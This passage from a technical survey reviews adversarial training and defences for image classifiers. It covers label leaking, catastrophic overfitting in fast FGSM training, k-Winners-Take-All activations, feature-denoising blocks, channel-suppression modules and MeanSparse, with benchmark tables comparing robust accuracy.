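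An ordinary network has to develop this kind of curvature during training, but an add-on that rounds values, changes them at random or abruptly switches them off can spoil the gradients from the first batch. The gap may therefore be large before the network has learnt anything. The developer then trains on weak examples and, if the final test uses the same attack, reports a high score. Against an attack designed for the add-on, the network can end up less robust than plain adversarial training would have made it, because it was never trained on strong examples.

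### Label leaking

An early sign of the problem was a network that classified attacked images better than clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with one-step attacks. Half of each batch consisted of attacked images, with random perturbation budgets of up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They compared FGSM, which uses the true label, with a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks.

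| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | Same | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| One step, least likely class | Many steps, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect in the first row label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. They believed the network learned to recognise this change and use it to predict the label. Under their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when they used the least likely class or an iterative attack, so they advised against measuring robustness with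 FGSM.

Removing the true label from the attack did not make the network robust, as the last row shows. An ordinarily trained network scored 0.7% under the same iterative attack at ε = 16, so adversarial training had raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Under an iterative version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget tested. The one-step scores above 70% were therefore due to a failing attack, even where no label had leaked.

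*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also questions whether the true label is essential, reporting the same effect in networks trained on examples made without true labels. It suggests that a step along the gradient can lower the loss of such a network, as in the one-pixel example, where FGSM moves the wrong way. This would explain accuracy above the clean level without any hidden code in the perturbation, although the two explanations could both hold.

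### Masked gradients after one-step training

Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap on the Inception v3 network of Kurakin and colleagues. They could not compute the true maximum loss, so they used the highest loss that an iterative attack found as a lower bound. On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of that value on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients had not vanished and were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in unhelpful directions.

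Attacks that avoided those gradients did much better. At a budget of 16/256, the one-step attack fooled the trained network on 26.6% of images, while examples transferred from an undefended Inception v4 fooled it on 36.3%. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moves the attack away from the distorted area around the original image. This raised the error rate to 64.8%, still using only one gradient. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the first gradient was worse than a random direction.

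The perturbations had also become weaker. Examples built on an ordinary Inception v3 fooled an undefended Inception v4 on 39.2% of images, while those built on the adversarially trained version fooled it on only 31.1%. This is good evidence that training had weakened the attack, because if the network had simply learned to withstand strong one-step perturbations, its own examples should have remained effective against other networks.

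Adding the random step to the inner attack did not solve the problem in the researchers' experiment. A network trained this way on MNIST correctly classified over 90% of examples from this attack, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. The researchers therefore proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some training examples using other, fixed networks, so the network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own weights.

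This gave limited protection. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, the highest error rate over a set of transfer attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The one-step attack reached 14% of the highest loss found, up from 8%, which indicates less masking. White-box attacks with a random first step or several steps remained about as successful as before. Generating examples on fixed networks gave the network in training less opportunity to mask gradients, but it did not produce the worst perturbations for that network.

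### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it takes little compute. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget, taking a somewhat larger step and clipping the result back to the budget. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for networks trained with the same speed-up techniques.

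| Inner attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues described their best version as being as effective as PGD training, but it scored 4.6 points lower in their own table. The two runs that scored zero matter more here. In both, accuracy under PGD collapsed suddenly during training, which they called catastrophic overfitting. They recovered some robustness by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping before the drop, which gave 38.86% for the first failed version and 40.38% for the other.

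Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. FGSM training can therefore produce genuine robustness for many epochs and then lose it within a single epoch.

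They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the best ℓ∞ perturbation if the gradient stays constant throughout the permitted region. They measured how far a network departs from this with gradient alignment:

E₍x,y₎,η [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random point within the budget. The value is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 if they are nearly perpendicular. It fell sharply at the collapse. The failure does not require a large network, because the researchers also produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards high gradient alignment.

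### Why a random start helps

Varied perturbation sizes were not necessary for robustness in a test by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. They trained with ten-step PGD but pushed every perturbation out to the full ε, and robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They were testing an explanation from Wong and colleagues, who thought that a random start helped FGSM training by making the examples more varied. Without a random start, FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

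They proposed that a random start works mainly by making the perturbation shorter. For a start drawn evenly from the permitted region and a step α of at most 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over this shorter distance. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Both figures come from runs with early stopping, so they measure robustness before any collapse.

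*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, in which the random start helps a network recover after a collapse has begun. In its experiment, training used FGSM without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust. The two explanations are compatible, since shorter perturbations could make collapses rarer and random starts could help the network recover from some of them.

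Neither effect fixes the problem permanently. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found 0% robust accuracy even with a random start. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that at a fixed budget, a random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Its method instead starts the attack from perturbations found earlier in training, which produces stronger examples with little extra computation.

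### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly try to keep the one-step attack accurate. *SORA* (2026) groups earlier remedies by strategy, including random noise, extra loss terms and step sizes that adapt to the training run. One 2025 method sets the step size for each image based on how closely the initial noise matches the gradient direction.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that for some training images, the inner attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these abnormal examples appear as a warning sign before catastrophic overfitting, when the network is only slightly distorted. The thesis adds a loss term, AAER, to discourage them, and reports that this eliminates catastrophic overfitting.

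Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches during plain FGSM training, along with a running average of its weights that gives recent values more influence. Within 100 batches, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout.

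He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the inner attack at each point. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value along this path, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. This directly supports the argument about the gap, because it shows that two sets of weights can have nearly the same training loss but very different robustness, and that minimizing the loss does not restore a collapsed network's robustness.

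Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with the averaged ones whenever PGD accuracy on a validation set drops more than eight points below its best value. This works only if the averaged network is itself robust, and plain FGSM training did not reliably make it so. He therefore combined the reset with extra loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it.

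The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for some of these methods on a ResNet-18. The figures for earlier methods come from the *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). Pan co-wrote that benchmark and followed its protocol. LIET, a 2025 method also by Pan and colleagues, aims to remove label information from the training examples.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
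| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Prior-guided starting points | 49.89% | 26.29% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| Pan's method with weight reset | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the validation set, so even plain FGSM does not score zero. Pan's method is more fairly compared with PGD training that also averages weights. It matches that baseline on CIFAR-10 and is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. The best one-step methods are therefore nearly as robust as PGD training at this budget and network size. One run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training.

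Their reliability is less certain. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. He also reports that one run of the unguarded method lost its robustness on the test set but kept high PGD accuracy on the validation images, so his trigger would miss this kind of collapse. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, AAER averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that some runs still collapsed.

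### k-Winners-Take-All activations

FGSM training damages gradients by accident. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to break them on purpose. They replaced the network's activation function, which is usually ReLU, max(0, y), with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

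For a layer with N outputs, k is γN rounded down, where γ is the sparsity ratio. The best reported robustness came with γ = 0.1, which keeps a tenth of the values.

Suppose a layer outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, −0.20) and k is 2. The activation passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, it passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). If the next layer multiplies the second value by 1 and the third by −3, their combined contribution jumps from 0.50 to −1.53. The gradient computed before the jump does not reflect it. Later layers can amplify the jump if it changes which values they pass on.

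Xiao and colleagues argued that the network would be hard to attack because its output contains such jumps close to almost every image. They argued that it would still be easy to train, because it has many more weights than inputs and so the training loss changes fairly smoothly with the weights. They also doubted that BPDA would work, since any smooth replacement would introduce errors at every layer that would build up.

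On CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, a ResNet-18 that combined the activation with PGD adversarial training had a worst accuracy of 50.7% across the attacks tested, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 78.9% compared with 83.5% for ReLU. White-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones, which usually counts as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested the developers' released networks and quoted the original claim as 50.0%. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, and the loss jumped up and down without steadily increasing. A plot of the network's outputs along a random direction showed many small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, so a gradient gave the slope of one plateau but no information about the next.

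They therefore averaged gradients over a wider area. At each step, they added 20,000 random perturbations to the current image, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, and computed

g(x) ∝ Σⱼ [ ∇ₓL(x + δⱼ) + ∇ₓL(x − δⱼ) ]

where the perturbations come in 10,000 pairs with opposite signs. The resulting direction reflects the general trend of the loss instead of a single plateau. Over 100 steps, the attack needs two million gradients per image, but it reduced accuracy to 0.16% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for the one without adversarial training.

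An attack with the usual gradients had found so few adversarial examples that almost all of the measured robustness was part of the gap. A ReLU network given plain adversarial training with PGD keeps over 40% accuracy under strong attacks, so the activation had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

A weak inner attack is the most likely cause, but the experiment does not rule out others. Tramèr and colleagues also suggested that the jumps could create new adversarial examples where a smoother network would be confidently correct. Training a k-Winners-Take-All network against the averaging attack would separate the two effects, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

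### Smooth activation functions

If unreliable gradients make adversarial training worse, more reliable ones should improve it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Smooth Adversarial Training*. ReLU is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They replaced it with functions whose slope changes gradually, such as SiLU, which computes y/(1 + e^(−y)). They aimed to give the inner attack more reliable gradients, whereas k-Winners-Take-All makes gradients less reliable.

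"Smooth Adversarial Training" trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step inner attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points, without extra computation. To find the source of the gain, the paper also tested networks that kept ReLU on the forward pass but used the slope of a smooth function on the backward pass, much as BPDA does. Using the smooth slope only in the inner attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Using it for the weight updates as well raised the gain to 3.9 points. The improvement therefore comes from both stronger training examples and better weight updates.

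Later work supports smooth activations but suggests that their benefit depends on the setting. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combined SiLU with larger models and weight averaging to produce its best networks. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) concluded that smooth activations help when a network is too small for adversarial training. The nine-point gain on ImageNet therefore doesn't reliably predict what a large CIFAR-10 network would gain.

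### Why weak defences do not add up

The k-Winners-Take-All result fits a wider pattern. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which they attributed to a weak inner attack. They list this problem for three of the defences they studied, including ME-Net, which reconstructs images from randomly chosen pixels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had earlier seen the same loss of robustness with thermometer encoding.

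Combining defences can also fail without adversarial training. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, attacked three combinations. The first was feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it. The second used a group of classifiers that specialise in different sets of classes, and the third joined three separate detectors of adversarial examples. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with small changes to the images.

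The case for such combinations usually relies on the components failing on different inputs. If two detectors each miss 10% of adversarial examples and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. This estimate applies to attacks made without knowledge of the detectors. An adaptive attacker needs only one input that passes both, and searches for it rather than drawing examples at random, for instance by adding the detectors' losses together.

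Adversarial training protects a network on its own, but how much of that protection survives in a hybrid probably depends on when the developer adds the second defence. A network that had already gone through adversarial training kept almost all of its robustness when MeanSparse was added. The k-Winners-Take-All activation, by contrast, was present during training, so it could weaken every adversarial example the network learned from.

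## Feature denoising inside the network

Developers can combine adversarial training with a feature-denoising block, which filters the network's intermediate values. The block usually uses smooth operations, so the inner attack still gets the gradients it needs to find strong training examples. By contrast, k-Winners-Take-All has discontinuities that made the inner attack fail. The best-known denoising block raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by about three percentage points. Later modules have had mixed results, and some lowered robustness under stronger attacks.

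### How pixel changes become false features

In a convolutional network, each channel of a feature map has high values where the network has detected a particular pattern in the image. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared the feature maps of clean and attacked images in an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16 on a pixel scale of 256. In one example, the network classified an attacked photograph of a digital clock as a space heater. Strong activations lay mostly on the object in clean images, but in attacked images they also appeared across the background, where there was nothing relevant to detect.

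The budget limits the change to each pixel but does not directly limit the change to the features. Small changes add up in a filter as they do in a linear classifier. If a filter covers 7 × 7 pixels in three colours and all 147 weights have size 0.1, an attacker with this budget can shift its output by up to 0.92. Later layers can add up these shifts in the same way. Xie and colleagues say the disturbance grows from layer to layer until the false activations can outweigh the true ones.

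They could show this noise in pictures but found it hard to measure. Adding a block and retraining the network changes the size and distribution of all its features, so noise levels in two networks are not directly comparable. The pictures give a reason to try denoising, but only accuracy under attack can show that it works.

### The denoising block

The block processes a feature map in three steps:

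1. A filter computes a denoised version of the map.
2. A 1×1 convolution multiplies the channel values at each position by a learned matrix, which is the same for all positions.
3. A residual connection adds the result to the block's original input.

If xᵢ is the list of channel values at position i, yᵢ its filtered version and W the learned matrix, the output is

zᵢ = xᵢ + W·yᵢ

The residual connection preserves information that the filter would otherwise destroy, and W, which is adjusted during training, controls how much of the filtered signal to mix in. Developers train the blocks together with the rest of the network on adversarial examples.

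The best filter in the experiments was non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces each point with a weighted average of all points in the image and gives more weight to similar ones. Applied to features, it computes

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ)·xⱼ

where the sum covers every position j, f measures how similar two positions are, and C sets the overall scale. Xie and colleagues tested two versions of f:

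- **Softmax form:** f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d), where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of channels. C is the sum of f over all j, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
- **Dot-product form:** f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ, and C is the number of positions N. This form has no learned parameters, and its weights need not add up to 1.

The softmax form uses the same weights as self-attention, the core operation in transformer networks. The main difference is that it averages the features themselves, whereas self-attention averages a learned transformation of them. Both forms compare every position with every other, so a map of 28 × 28 positions needs about 615,000 comparisons. Xie and colleagues also tried filters that need less computation because they use only a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. These were a plain mean, a median and a bilateral filter, which weights neighbours by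 similarity.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels. Three positions hold (1, 0), and the fourth holds (1, 0.6). The 1s are true signal, and the 0.6 is a false activation caused by an attack.

In the dot-product form, the noisy position has a similarity of 1 with each clean position and 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 with itself. Its filtered value is

¼ [3 × 1 × (1, 0) + 1.36 × (1, 0.6)] = (1.09, 0.204)

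A clean position has a similarity of 1 with all four positions, so its filtered value is

¼ [3 × (1, 0) + (1, 0.6)] = (1, 0.15)

The table adds the softmax form, with θ and φ set to leave the features unchanged.

| Position | Before filtering | Dot-product form | Softmax form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three clean positions | (1, 0) | (1, 0.15) | (1, 0.15) |
| Noisy position | (1, 0.6) | (1.09, 0.204) | (1, 0.18) |

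The false signal at the noisy position falls from 0.6 to about 0.20, but 0.15 spreads to each clean position, so the total rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.654. The filter still helps because it replaces one strong false activation with several weak ones, which later layers can more easily suppress.

The residual connection then adds the original 0.6 back. If W is the identity matrix, the block's output at the noisy position is (2.09, 0.804). The false signal has grown from 0.6 to 0.804 but has fallen from 60% to 38% of the true signal at that position.

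An attacker who knows about the filter can exploit its limits. If the false activation is 3 instead of 0.6, the noisy position has a similarity of 10 with itself, and the dot-product form raises the false signal to 7.5, while the softmax form leaves it almost unchanged at 2.98. Amplification is less likely in a real feature map, which has far more positions, because the dot-product form divides by the number of positions. Neither form can reduce a false signal that is equally strong at every position, since there is no clean position to average it with.

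### The ImageNet experiment

Xie and colleagues added four softmax blocks to a ResNet-152, one after each main stage, and trained it only on adversarial images. They generated these images with targeted PGD, an attack aimed at making the network predict a particular wrong class, which they picked at random for each image. The attack used 30 steps and a budget of 16/256, about four times the usual ImageNet budget. They tested the networks with targeted PGD at the same budget and counted any wrong answer as an error, whether or not it was the target.

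| System | Clean accuracy | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing, Inception v3 | – | 27.9% | – |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-101 | – | 49.7% | – |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The first row shows the best earlier result, from adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that rewards a network for giving similar logits to the clean and attacked versions of an image. That result used a different network and training set-up, so the rise from 27.9% to 55.7% doesn't measure the effect of denoising. Adversarial training of the ResNet-152 alone reached 52.5%, and adding the denoising blocks raised this by 3.2 points.

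Training that baseline took about thirty times as much compute as ordinary training because each update used thirty attack steps. Without the blocks, the ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, or more than 6,600 GPU hours. Using a strong inner attack at this scale probably accounts for much of the improvement over the earlier system, although the larger network also helped.

The gain from the denoising blocks is unlikely to come from obfuscated gradients. The attacker could differentiate through the blocks, and accuracy fell from 55.7% after 10 attack steps to 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. It changed little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The blocks still added 3.4 percentage points after 2,000 steps, slightly more than after 10.

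### Black-box tests and the 2018 competition

The blocks also helped against black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) with a budget of 32/256, twice the training budget. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly.

| Network | Accuracy against all five attacks |
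|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence competition | 0.04% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four blocks containing only the 1×1 convolution | 44.1% |
| With four dot-product blocks | 46.2% |
| With four softmax blocks | 46.4% |
| With a softmax block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner filtered noise from the pixels instead of the features. It was especially weak against two of the attacks and scored 13.4% when those two were excluded. Adversarial training again accounts for most of the difference between the first and last rows.

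A network with denoising blocks after every residual block won the defence track of the 2018 competition. It kept 50.6% accuracy on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet, against 48 black-box attacks that its developers had not seen. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and all the other teams scored below 10%. The test was demanding, but it compared complete systems, so the ten-point lead cannot be credited to denoising alone.

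Against an attacker with full access, the winning network was no better overall than the ResNet-152 with only four blocks. It scored 56.0% after ten PGD steps and 40.4% after 100, while the ResNet-152 scored 55.7% and 45.5%. The two had different base architectures and slightly different training settings, so the winning network's lower score at 100 steps may not be due to its extra blocks. Still, the black-box gain from adding more blocks is weak evidence that they would help against white-box attacks.

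### How much of the gain is denoising

Adding blocks also adds parameters and depth, which can improve a network without removing any noise. Xie and colleagues controlled for this with "null" blocks, which have the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but no filter, and add exactly as many parameters as the dot-product blocks. In the black-box test, the null blocks gained 1.0 point and the dot-product blocks 3.1, so averaging across positions accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

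In white-box tests, every type of denoising block beat both the null blocks and four ordinary residual blocks. In the black-box test, however, the local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null blocks. Averaging over the whole feature map therefore seems to matter more than smoothing small neighbourhoods.

Denoising blocks need a 1×1 convolution and a residual connection as well as a filter. When Xie and colleagues removed the convolution from the softmax blocks, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% after ten attack steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% after 100. The ResNet-152 without any blocks still had 39.2% after 2,000 steps, so blocks without the convolution appear to be worse than no blocks. Without the residual connection, the training loss did not decrease.

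The networks' clean accuracy complicates the denoising explanation. The blocks changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points under ordinary training but raised it by 3.0 points under adversarial training, almost as much as they raised robust accuracy. Many of the extra images that the network classified correctly under attack may therefore be ones that the baseline got wrong even without an attack.

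Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly estimates the share of correct answers that survive the attack. After 2,000 steps, the baseline keeps 62.9% of its correct answers and the denoising network keeps 65.2%. If the denoising network had kept only 62.9%, it would have scored 41.1%, so about 1.9 points of its 3.4-point lead correspond to its higher clean accuracy. Denoising could still be the cause of those 1.9 points, because a filter that makes attacked training images easier to learn from could improve clean accuracy too. But the split suggests that the blocks help adversarial training in general at least as much as they remove noise during a particular attack.

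### What random targets leave open

A targeted attack with a random target is usually weaker than an untargeted one, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look nothing like the image. Suppose the correct class scores 2 points above the closest wrong class and 12 above the random target, and the attacker can shift the difference between any two scores by 6. An attack on the closest class succeeds easily, but one on the random target can't close the gap and causes an error only if it happens to raise another class above the correct one.

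The 42.6% figure is therefore an upper bound that an untargeted attack could lower considerably. It is not comparable with AutoAttack scores at 4/255, because the perturbation budget is about four times as large but the attacker must produce one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. The attack used in training was also targeted, so the network never trained on the perturbations that an untargeted attacker would look for.

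Comparing the networks with and without denoising blocks is fairer because both faced the same attack, but a small lead under one attack can disappear under a stronger one. This happened to several later modules that also try to remove harmful signals from the features.

### Suppressing misleading channels

Later designs often work on whole channels instead of positions in the feature map. *CIFS* (2021) compared average channel activations in normally and adversarially trained networks. The last linear layer gives each channel a weight for each class, so a channel can count for or against the correct class. On attacked images, adversarial training strengthened the channels that supported the correct class and weakened those that counted against it, which brought the activations closer to those on clean images.

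Channel-wise activation suppression (CAS), another method from 2021, tries to strengthen this effect by adding a module with a small auxiliary classifier, whose weights show how relevant each channel is to a class. The module rescales the channels using the weights for the correct label during training and for the auxiliary classifier's predicted label at inference. CIFS also selects channels according to their estimated importance for each image.

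For example, suppose channel A supports the class "automobile" with a weight of 2 and channel B counts against it with a weight of −1.5. On a clean image, the activations are 1.0 and 0.1, and the score is 2.0 − 0.15 = 1.85. An attack changes the activations to 0.7 and 0.8, which lowers the score to 0.2. If the module switches off channel B, the score recovers to 1.4. But if the attack also makes the auxiliary classifier predict "truck", and channel B supports that class, the module may switch off channel A instead. The automobile score then falls to −1.2, compared with 0.2 without the module.

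A June 2026 retest suggests that this risk matters in practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* retrained several modules with their official code and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The retest covered 18 combinations of three datasets, two networks and three types of adversarial training. Two of the types, TRADES and MART, use both clean and attacked images in the training loss. The table compares each network with and without the module, using the same training method.

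| Module | Approach | Combinations improved | Mean change (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Suppresses channels | 0 of 18 | −1.25 | −2.13 to −0.68 |
| CIFS | Selects channels by importance | 0 of 18 | −1.11 | −1.82 to −0.51 |
| FSR | Separates and recalibrates features | 14 of 18 | +0.21 | −1.80 to +1.64 |
| FTA2C | Recalibrates and aligns features | 11 of 18 | +0.13 | −1.63 to +1.70 |
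| FPCM | Adjusts low and high frequencies in the features | 12 of 18 | +0.50 | −2.42 to +2.99 |
| A3 | Rescales channels, with extra training losses | 18 of 18 | +2.28 | +0.87 to +4.26 |

On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, CAS raised accuracy from 49.12% to 50.02% under 20-step PGD and from 48.19% to 50.20% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, accuracy fell from 44.28% to 43.40%. CAS therefore probably made the simpler attacks less effective without making the network more robust.

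The developers of A3, who ran the retest, are independent of the developers of CAS and CIFS but have an interest in the result. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance, but CAS and CIFS lost accuracy in every combination, which is hard to explain by random variation between training runs.

### Separating and recalibrating features

Suppressing a feature also removes any useful information it contains. Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), published in 2023, tries to repair unreliable features instead. A learned mask splits each activation into two parts. If an activation is 0.8 and its mask value is 0.9, FSR treats 0.72 as robust and 0.08 as non-robust. Small additional networks then adjust the non-robust part, and FSR adds the two parts back together.

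The mask has to make nearly binary choices without blocking gradients. FSR therefore uses a Gumbel-Softmax function, a smooth random switch whose output is usually close to 0 or 1. Because the function is smooth, the inner attack and the weight updates can both use gradients that pass through the mask, as with smooth activation functions. In FSR's experiments, using a hard threshold instead gave worse results.

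In the 2026 retest, FSR's largest gain against AutoAttack was on the PGD-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 44.28% to 45.92%, but clean accuracy fell by more, from 85.04% to 82.78%. On CIFAR-100, FSR lowered the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 by 1.42 points. The module adds only 11% more parameters to the ResNet-18 and about 4% more computation, but its average gain of 0.21 points is too small to rely on.

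A3, the module with the best results in the retest, learns a mask over the channels and rescales their activations. During training, it produces an attenuated and an amplified version of the features. Extra loss terms penalise the network when an attacked image's attenuated features give a higher loss than its amplified ones. They also keep the attenuated outputs for clean and attacked images similar. At inference, the module uses only the attenuated version.

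Its developers also tested a trained network with the module switched off, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of rescaling at inference. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without A3 | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off at inference | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on at inference | 58.66% | 47.28% |

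Of the 3.0 points gained under AutoAttack, 2.4 remain when the module is off, so they must come from what the network learned with the module and its extra losses. Switching on the rescaling adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most likely, the rescaling mainly makes PGD less effective, and an attack designed for A3 might remove the last 0.6 points as well.

More filtering does not necessarily help. Placing A3 after each of the last two blocks of the ResNet-18 reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 36.87%, more than seven points below the network without the module. Setting one group of masked channels to zero at inference gave 46.55%, slightly worse than leaving the features unchanged. These results support FSR's premise that removing features outright is a poor strategy, but they don't show that recalibrating them reliably improves robustness.

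### MeanSparse and filters added after training

Developers add MeanSparse to a network after adversarial training, which avoids the risk of weakening the inner attack. It replaces each feature value that lies within a threshold of its channel's mean with the mean itself, and leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, the values 2.1 and 2.25 both become 2.0, while 2.35 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to the network's accuracy but are useful to an attacker.

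The operator is flat within the threshold, as in the rounding example. Its gradient there is zero, so a thorough test needs BPDA. The table gives the RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Dataset and base network | Base network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
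| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain of one to two points becomes a loss of 0.4 to 2.1 points. The comparison is reasonably fair to MeanSparse because the BPDA attack uses automatic versions of PGD that are also part of AutoAttack, and the base networks contain no operator for BPDA to replace. MeanSparse changes clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On ImageNet, the MeanSparse paper reported a gain of only 0.08 points under AutoAttack, which is too small to matter even without a stronger attack.

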